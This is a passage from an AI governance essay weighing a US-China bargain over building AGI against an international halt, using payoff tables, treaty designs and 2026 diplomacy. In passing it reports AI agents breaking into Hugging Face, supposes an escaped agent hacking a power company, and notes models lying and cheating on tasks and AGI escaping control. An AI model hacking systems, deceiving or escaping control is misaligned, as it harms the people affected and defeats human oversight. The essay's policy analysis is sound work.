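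The argument about numbers is a reasonable case that a coalition is much better than a dictator, but it gives a Nigerian or an Indonesian no reason to trust the coalition. The nine founders could represent their 760 million people perfectly and still ignore everyone else. Good standing is meant to make up for this, but countries that have it would receive money and promises instead of votes. It isn't clear that they could vote with the shares they received, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership.

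In principle, any country could join the consortium, but Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security might require limiting access to the most advanced work to researchers from a few countries. Other members would support the ban and receive benefits without seeing what the laboratory was building. The middle-power partnership would mostly help countries that already had researchers, computers or money to contribute, though others might join as research partners.

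A UN scientific panel suggests that countries left out of these projects can still use existing AI, adapt free models to local needs or build specialised systems, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thinks good local data is the most reusable investment and currently gets the least money. Abecassis and colleagues reply that free models may not stay near the frontier, because governments will probably stop companies from releasing any that could help people make weapons. A hospital in Kenya may never need a frontier model, but adapting a free one would not protect Kenya from a country that had AGI.

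## Would China and other outsiders accept the bargain?

Forethought's plan would ask China to stop training frontier models while a US-led coalition built AGI. China would compare its promised share of the benefits with what it could get by refusing, and would account for the risk that the coalition would break its promise.

### What could China get by refusing?

China could race to build AGI, steal the leader's model, sabotage the leader's data centres, or wait and buy whatever AI other countries were willing to sell. A deal has to be worth more to China than the best of these alternatives.

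Suppose the gains from AGI total 100. The country that gets AGI first takes 90 and leaves 10 for the other. If AI escapes control or a war breaks out, both get nothing.

| What China does | China is first | The United States is first | Disaster | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 30% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| Steals the leader's model | 25% | 55% | 20% | 28 |
| Sabotages the leader | 20% | 40% | 40% | 22 |
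| Waits | 5% | 85% | 10% | 13 |

Racing is China's best alternative, at 32. The United States can expect 48 from the same race.

Now suppose a single careful American project would have only a 10% risk of disaster. China would gain from any guaranteed share of 36 or more, and the United States could give away up to 46 and still do better than by racing, so a share of 40 would suit both. This deal is possible only because the risk is lower. If China thought an American project was as dangerous as a race, no division of the gains would make both countries better off.

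The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese leaders believe they can control their own AI companies and worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. The think tank wanted American officials to brief China on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and to answer questions. An honest briefing would make racing look worse to China, but it could also make an American monopoly look worse.

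The calculation so far assumes that China is certain to get its share. Suppose instead that it would get only 10 if the United States broke its promise. China should then accept an offer of 40 only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 85%. For an offer of 46, the chance must be above 71%. If China thought the chance was only 50%, it would want more than 61, and the United States would rather race than give away that much. An American government that planned to cheat could promise 61, or even 90, so a very generous offer might be a warning sign.

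### Why is the promise so hard to believe?

Countries often keep expensive promises because they still need something from the other side. The United States pays interest on the hundreds of billions of dollars it owes China because a default would make it harder to borrow from anyone. A country with AGI might not need foreign lenders, goods or workers, or fear any foreign army, and China would then be relying on that country's generosity.

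Political scientists such as James Fearon have long used this commitment problem to explain why a country may attack a rival that is gaining strength. AGI could shift power much faster than economic growth does, and perhaps permanently.

Even a sincere president can't bind the next one. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and several forecasts put AGI after that. Chinese officials will also remember that in 2018 Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, which President Obama's government had negotiated three years earlier.

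### What would make it more believable?

The two countries could make concessions in stages. China might cancel one large training run, the United States might allow one shipment of chips, and inspectors might check both before the next exchange. A side that was cheated would lose only one stage's concessions. But the last stage is the most important, when China falls too far behind to restart its programme. A record of honest small exchanges is weak evidence about what the United States would do then, because it would have had much more to lose by cheating in the earlier stages.

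Another remedy is to reduce the harm to China if the United States breaks its promise. Suppose China received part of its share in advance, or kept enough chips and engineers to be sure of 30 whatever the United States did. It would then accept an offer of 40 if it thought the chance of full payment was at least 56%, rather than 85%. But the chips and engineers that protected China would also help it race again, so the builder would have less of a monopoly.

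China could also hold one of the keys or kill switches that Forethought and Bostrom propose for allies and investors. If China could shut down the builder's data centres, the United States would have a strong reason to share the benefits as promised. But China could also use that power to demand more than it had agreed to. Shared physical control therefore works best if several countries must act together, including some that neither the United States nor China controls.

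Inspectors could check whether China was secretly training a frontier model by counting advanced chips, comparing the count with manufacturers' sales records, and monitoring how large data centres use the chips. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project that needed 18 months, they would have an 85% chance of finding it in time. If AI researchers helped the project finish in six months, the chance would fall to 47%.

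Verification of this kind helps the United States more than China, because inspectors can find out what a Chinese data centre is doing today but not what an American president will do with AGI in 2032. Inspectors could still check that the builder was following agreed safety rules and had installed the shared controls.

China could threaten to limit rare earth exports to a builder that cheated. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and its export limits helped bring the United States to a trade truce in 2025. The threat would work while American factories needed Chinese materials, but it would be much weaker once a country's AGI had found substitutes.

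### Would American threats bring China to a deal?

Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their proposal on China's refusal to accept permanent second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for an agreement that slows development in both countries.

The earlier example shows why the terms of such a deal matter. If slowing down guaranteed an American victory, China would get 9, far less than the 32 it expects from racing. Suppose instead that slowing down halved the risk of disaster and left the two countries' relative chances of winning unchanged. The deal would then be worth 36 to China and 54 to the United States, more than either expects from racing. Neither would have to believe a promise to share AGI later, although each would need to check that the other had slowed down. This makes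 a mutual slowdown much easier to accept than the bargain, under which China would stop while somebody else continues.

Throttling China's access to chips would make refusing the bargain less attractive. If tighter limits cut China's chance of winning the race from 30% to 10% and raised the American chance to 70%, racing would be worth only 16 to China. China would then accept a share of 28 if it thought it had at least a 43% chance of being paid. The United States wouldn't offer much more than 28, because it would be more confident of winning.

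China might respond to throttling with theft, sabotage or a move against Taiwan. The threat of throttling also works only if China believes the United States would lift the limits once China cooperated. If Chinese officials think Washington will hold them back whatever they do, they have no reason to make concessions.

Others would refuse to ease chip controls in return for safety promises. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) wants Trump to preserve American leverage on technology, Taiwan and Iran, and to judge summits by whether governments carry out their commitments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports talks but rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low.

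This is a strong objection to selling chips for a bare promise, because China would still have the chips if it later broke the promise. The objection is weaker if the United States rents out computing power, because the provider can cut it off. Renting would be the easiest concession to reverse, but the United States has made it harder to offer. In November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

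Washington has already given away some of its leverage. In December 2025, Trump decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw no sign that China had given anything in return, and pointed out that Trump had won a trade truce six weeks earlier without offering chips. China is also determined to make its own chips, which is a reason for the United States to bargain while American chips are still valuable. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so there may be less hurry.

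AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would tie the quality of the chips it exports to the quality of those China makes. Chinese companies would get better chips as their own industry improved, while the American advantage would stay roughly constant. But a permanently fixed gap is very close to the permanent second place that Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject. China may also want the chips less than Washington assumes. Its companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, yet by November Bessent was describing a "paucity of orders".

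### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that they were hard to add while the two countries were competing. Bessent had the narrower goal of keeping powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Both governments could share that goal without trusting each other with AGI.

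The Center for American Progress hoped that officials would use the dialogue planned for September to discuss slowing down. Bessent ruled out a pause on 8 September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Despite a report that the AI discussion would not take place, it was held as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed on 24 September.

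Xi was in Washington for a state visit that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the results. They include a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list mentions neither pacing AI development nor dividing AGI's gains, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

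The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is less dramatic than it sounds, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

In November, Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, so that no major operation would begin without a person taking part. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it would be hard to verify. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described a wider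 disagreement over rules. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could be very useful. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could prevent retaliation. But neither government has agreed to refrain from building AGI or offered the other a share of it. Xiao considers any sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and would start with narrow problems that both countries recognise.

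### What does China offer?

China has its own plan for sharing AI. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for countries to cooperate on data centres, computing power, open-source software and safety testing. It gives the United Nations a central role and promises to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the day the plan came out.

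A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organisation will be based in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" for all humanity.

At its launch, Xi emphasised openness, which outside observers took to mean models that anyone can download. He also called for AI to remain under human control. Some experts thought that second point would allow China to restrict open models if they became dangerous.

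Like the bargain, China's offer includes sharing, but China has not offered to stop training frontier models and doesn't ask others to stop. Giving models away also helps Chinese companies win users abroad, so it isn't purely a sacrifice. But a country that wants AI now may value a model it can keep on its own computers more than an American promise about profits in the 2030s.

Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for discussing rules with the United States: negotiators must separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and American rules must bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already meets much of the second condition, because it restricts releases of its own companies' models but exempts Chinese models that anyone can download. However, the American licensing system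 is secret, so China can't easily check how strict it is.

The first condition would be harder to meet. American officials see chip controls as a security measure, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks China would share safety methods on equal terms but would refuse to join a system whose rules the United States had written alone. Forethought's treaty would be such a system unless China helped negotiate it.

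Chinese negotiators also have a historical reason to be wary. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes how its writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had gradually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union." Arms control didn't cause the Soviet collapse, but the remark shows how a deal that keeps the peace can look like a slow win for the stronger side.

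### What would poorer countries accept?

Laos can't race to AGI, so it gives up almost nothing by promising not to. If the offer has no other conditions, even a one-in-ten chance of a small share of the benefits would make Laos better off. But since Laos couldn't race anyway, the builder has little reason to offer it anything.

Poorer countries have asked for more than a payment. In July 2024, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The governments of poorer countries want computing power, training, data in their own languages and a say in the rules. A share of future profits would provide none of these until AGI made money.

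Outsiders have some bargaining power. AI companies need minerals, electricity and customers, and an international agreement needs broad support to look legitimate. Competition between the United States and China also helps, because a country that dislikes one's offer can turn to the other.

The American counterpart to China's organisation is Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that the United States launched in December 2025. Its members cooperate on what AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and India and Gulf states joined later. Members get investment and a safer place in the supply chain, but not ownership of AGI or votes over how the builder uses it.

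Pax Silica gives its members a reason to work with the United States, but it favours countries that have something the chip industry needs. A poor country without minerals or cheap energy has little to contribute. Forethought's plan would be more generous to such a country, which could earn good standing just by holding back.

China's free models could make poorer countries less willing to accept the bargain. If China stayed outside and kept releasing models close to the frontier, these countries could use them without accepting American terms. If China joined, they would stop getting new ones, so they would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access before supporting the deal.

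### Does calling a rival a bad actor make agreement harder?

An American who wants trusted democracies to build AGI first will usually have to explain why China shouldn't, which can make China less likely to believe the American promise to share the benefits. If Washington describes the Chinese government as too wicked to have AGI, Chinese officials may doubt that Washington would later give that government 40% of the gains. American voters might also punish a president who kept that promise.

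The dispute over Anthropic suggests that such language antagonises Beijing. Amodei's essays want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and CCTV attacked Anthropic by name while setting out its conditions for talks, asking why China should restrict its models before the United States had investigated companies like Anthropic. Xiao also argues that talk of an "AI race" increases mistrust. But Anthropic supports export controls as well as criticising China, so Beijing may object mainly to the controls.

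Friendly words between leaders have not been enough to secure a bargain either. Trump and Xi hugged at the airport in Shenzhen, and Trump spoke of his "very special relationship" with "my friend". But three days before they met, Trump's government had tightened the limits on China's access to chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which is still far from a deal on who builds AGI.

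Harsh words don't always prevent agreement. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and four years later signed a treaty with it to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles. A change of Soviet leader helped. Neither side had to think well of the other, either, because both gave up missiles and could send inspectors.

The AGI bargain would need more trust than that, since only one side would give up its programme. Negotiators could make agreement easier by criticising conduct that a rival can change, such as smuggling chips or hiding test results. A Chinese laboratory can publish its safety tests next month if it would gain something by doing so. But if Washington objects to China's whole system of government, Beijing can't satisfy it without giving up power, and has no reason to try.

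## Would it be better if nobody built it yet?

If nobody built AGI yet, neither the United States nor China would have to rely on the other's generosity. Some supporters of a halt think nobody could control AGI. Others think nobody has the right to build it without asking everyone else, even if someone could control it.

### Good intentions and unsolved alignment

Suppose a well-meaning builder that controls its AGI has a 90% chance of using it well, and a ruthless one has a 10% chance. Choosing the well-meaning builder would raise the chance of a good outcome from 9% to 81% if each had a 90% chance of keeping control, but only from 1% to 9% if each had a 10% chance. If nobody can control AGI, it doesn't matter who builds it, as Tegmark argues.

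Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Developers train a model by automatically adjusting billions or trillions of numbers. They don't write its goals in code, and nobody can edit the numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal. Companies have tried to stop their models from lying to users and cheating on tasks, but have not fully succeeded. Much harder problems may appear only when AI is so powerful that people could not recover from a mistake.

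This is a good argument against relying on a builder's kindness, but a weaker one against relying on its caution. A careful builder could refuse to finish an AGI it didn't know how to align, but it would still need everyone else to stop, so it would have the same reason to want a halt.

Many researchers are more hopeful, and some expect AI to do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. They also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A person can therefore support a halt without thinking disaster is likely, as long as a halt would reduce the risk.

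### How the draft agreement would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If just the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore drafted an agreement for a coalition, led by the two countries, that would eventually include nearly every country. Others would join to gain security and access to permitted AI, or to avoid sanctions.

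The rules for training a new model would depend on how many arithmetic operations it used:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

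People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The limits are strict enough that nobody could retrain DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, from scratch, because that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The draft would also restrict research, because better methods cut the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model by about two thirds each year. Groups of up to 16 H100 chips would not be monitored. At the speed assumed earlier for Forethought's limit, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if methods kept improving at the same rate for five years, the same chips could then take about a week to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today, and nobody would have to report it.

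The coalition would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, but would allow work on narrow tools. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

Besides counting chips and monitoring data centres, inspectors would interview researchers, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work. Intelligence agencies and police would help find chips already sold, using electricity records and tips from whistleblowers. A new technique in an approved training run would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban. The coalition would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

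Scher and colleagues thought these rules would probably be enough if governments adopted them soon. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models. According to Amodei, AI systems were already helping to build their successors in the summer of 2026. A halt that began now might therefore need much more intrusive controls than those in the draft.

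### Building AGI without people's consent

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay from April 2023, makes an argument that would still apply if researchers solved alignment. It first argues that people may risk their own lives, but a company that builds AGI also risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, and promising them a share of the benefits doesn't excuse this. The author, who is nearsighted, would not thank a stranger for drugging them in an alley and performing laser eye surgery, even if the operation went well.

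An aligned AGI would also spread its creator's values. The creator might be a dictator, a company with rules designed around its profits, or a kind person with blind spots. Many people would object to a world without work or death, however pleasant its designers thought it was. Some of them govern countries with nuclear weapons and might attack the AGI's data centres to prevent such a world.

In the essay's thought experiment, you are about to launch an aligned AGI by pressing a button. First you must explain the consequences to all 8 billion people, one at a time, and each may shoot you without punishment. The author guesses that you would be dead before you reached the hundredth person.

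This shows that unanimous consent is impossible, but that is true of almost any big change. If one person in 100 would shoot you, your chance of surviving the first 1,000 would be less than 1 in 20,000, whether the button launched an AGI or a vaccination campaign. You might not survive announcing a halt either, since some people in the queue would be dying of diseases that AGI might cure.

In his reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the related objection that the basic argument also applies to industrialisation, which changed everyone's life without their consent and greatly improved living conditions. He also doubted that one creator's values would win, because if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that instead.

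Christiano still wanted AGI to arrive more slowly, for narrower reasons. Countries may have to use AI in their armies to keep up with rivals, even if automated soldiers could stage a coup. A country with good reason to keep AI out of its army could then reasonably see a rival's AGI as a threat. He also thought the world would gain little from getting AGI a few months sooner, so small improvements in governance could justify a six-month delay. Only the danger of catastrophic or irreversible harm would justify a ten-year delay.

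The essay's author answered that they had mostly been thinking of a sudden takeoff in which one AGI quickly overpowers everyone. They added that even a slower transition would differ from industrialisation, because an army of aligned AGIs, unlike human soldiers, can't mutiny.

Much of this disagreement is about how many AGIs there will be. Christiano's comparison is a good one if people can choose among competing systems, but people who dislike a builder's values can't go elsewhere if that builder can dominate everyone. The consent argument is a bigger problem for the bargain than for competition among many developers, because the bargain deliberately creates a single builder.

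### Can compensation replace consent?

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) applies the fairness argument for sharing to a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. The paper generalises this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which people should be compensated for risks that others impose on them. The principle matters most when nobody could compensate them after the harm, for instance because they would be dead.

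The right amount could be very large. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth more than $1 million. The Windfall Clause, in the earlier example, would raise $26 a person. But AGI could make much larger payments affordable. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its recent size, 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year. That would add up to $1 million in 25 years.

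Governments sometimes pay compensation instead of getting consent. They can take a farmer's field for a railway if they pay for it, though an elected legislature has usually authorised this and a court can review the price. The same rule doesn't apply to surgery, where a doctor can't operate on a healthy adult who refuses, however much the doctor offers to pay.

AGI would put people's lives at stake, as surgery does, but like a railway, nobody can build it only for those who agree. Since individual consent is impossible, the best substitute is probably for public bodies in many countries to approve the risk. Sharing the gains would make approval more likely and be fairer to people who were outvoted. But a builder that paid everyone and let nobody refuse would still have made the decision for them, and no payment would satisfy people who object to the world AGI would create.

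### What would waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that is dangerous to have but also dangerous to refuse.

Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it immediately would give people a higher life expectancy than never building it if the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

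Supporters of a temporary halt want to build AGI later, when it is safer. The table applies Bostrom's life expectancies to a ten-year halt, on the assumption that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that people would keep dying at the current rate during the halt.

| Risk of killing everyone today | Risk after ten years | Average years of life if launched today | Average years of life if launched after ten years |
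|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 700 | 990 |
| 20% | 10% | 1,120 | 990 |
| 50% | 40% | 700 | 660 |

By this measure, a long halt is worthwhile only if the risk is high and researchers can reduce it a lot. Bostrom's models usually favour delays of less than ten years. Old, sick and poor people tend to benefit most from an early launch, because they cannot wait as long or have less to lose.

This is a strong argument against an indefinite ban, but it includes only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who cares about them should accept a longer delay. A critic commenting on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the version of the paper posted on LessWrong, complained that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view, not endorsing it as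 the whole truth. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent".

Medical progress could also continue during a halt to AGI. The aggression essay favours specialised tools, such as AI that predicts protein shapes, and MIRI's draft would allow them. If such tools slowed ageing, fewer people would die while waiting for AGI. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that reduced age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AGI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years would without the breakthrough.

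### Would a halt hold?

A reader of the aggression essay predicted that governments would condemn AGI in public while building it in secret. The author replied that the same could be said of biological weapons, yet the world has managed so far. That comparison is not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme. However, MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors, which the 1972 treaty lacked.

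Training will also get easier. If methods kept improving at the current rate for ten years, training an equally capable model would take about 59,000 times fewer operations. If the research ban slowed the improvement to 20% a year, it would take only about six times fewer. Over a long halt, the ban on research would matter more than the limit on chips. It would also be harder to enforce, because a researcher can work out a new idea on paper.

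Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armed forces, moving AI development to places with less public oversight. If research on chips and algorithms continued, AI could improve dangerously fast once the pause ended. Governments might also build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause and then misuse it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but answer that without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence.

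### Who supports a halt?

The 2025 statement on superintelligence combined the technical and consent arguments by calling for a ban until there was both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it.

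In September 2026, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Unlike the statement, his proposal would make the ban permanent. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That would cover AGI, so the law would prohibit even a trusted builder from making it, however generously they planned to share the benefits.

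Most Americans want AI to slow down, but their support for a halt depends on the question:

- In 2025, 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.
- Transformer reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.
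- In May 2026, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).
- In June, a majority of likely voters preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026).
- In September, more than two-thirds of voters supported the Sanders proposal, as Common Dreams reported.

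People may support a pause when asked only about that, but prefer regulation when it is one of the options. These polls also don't measure consent outside the United States.

There is less evidence on how many experts want a halt. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI at 10% or more. Some of those researchers would presumably favor more safety work over a halt.

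### Halting first and building together later

Whether governments halt AGI development or build AGI together, they need to ban large training runs outside any joint project and have inspectors check for them. Forethought's limit on training runs is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, so inspectors who could enforce MIRI's limit could also enforce Forethought's. Governments could therefore start counting chips and training inspectors before they decide whether to build AGI.

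MIRI's draft even allows for a joint project later. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had years of proven success, experts agreed on how to align superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Another possible condition is a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

This order could make the bargain easier to negotiate, because both countries could settle the shares and voting rules before either had AGI. But the United States would give up much of its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and American officials who expect to win the race would see that as a large sacrifice.

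Bostrom would often prefer to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to advance fastest when researchers can study the actual system. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Bostrom's pause would be safer in a joint project with no close rivals, but the builder would still have to keep the AGI from escaping and thieves from copying it.

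Ending a halt could be as hard as starting one. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the limits. Either could refuse until it got a larger share of the joint project, so a halt that both expected to be temporary could last indefinitely.
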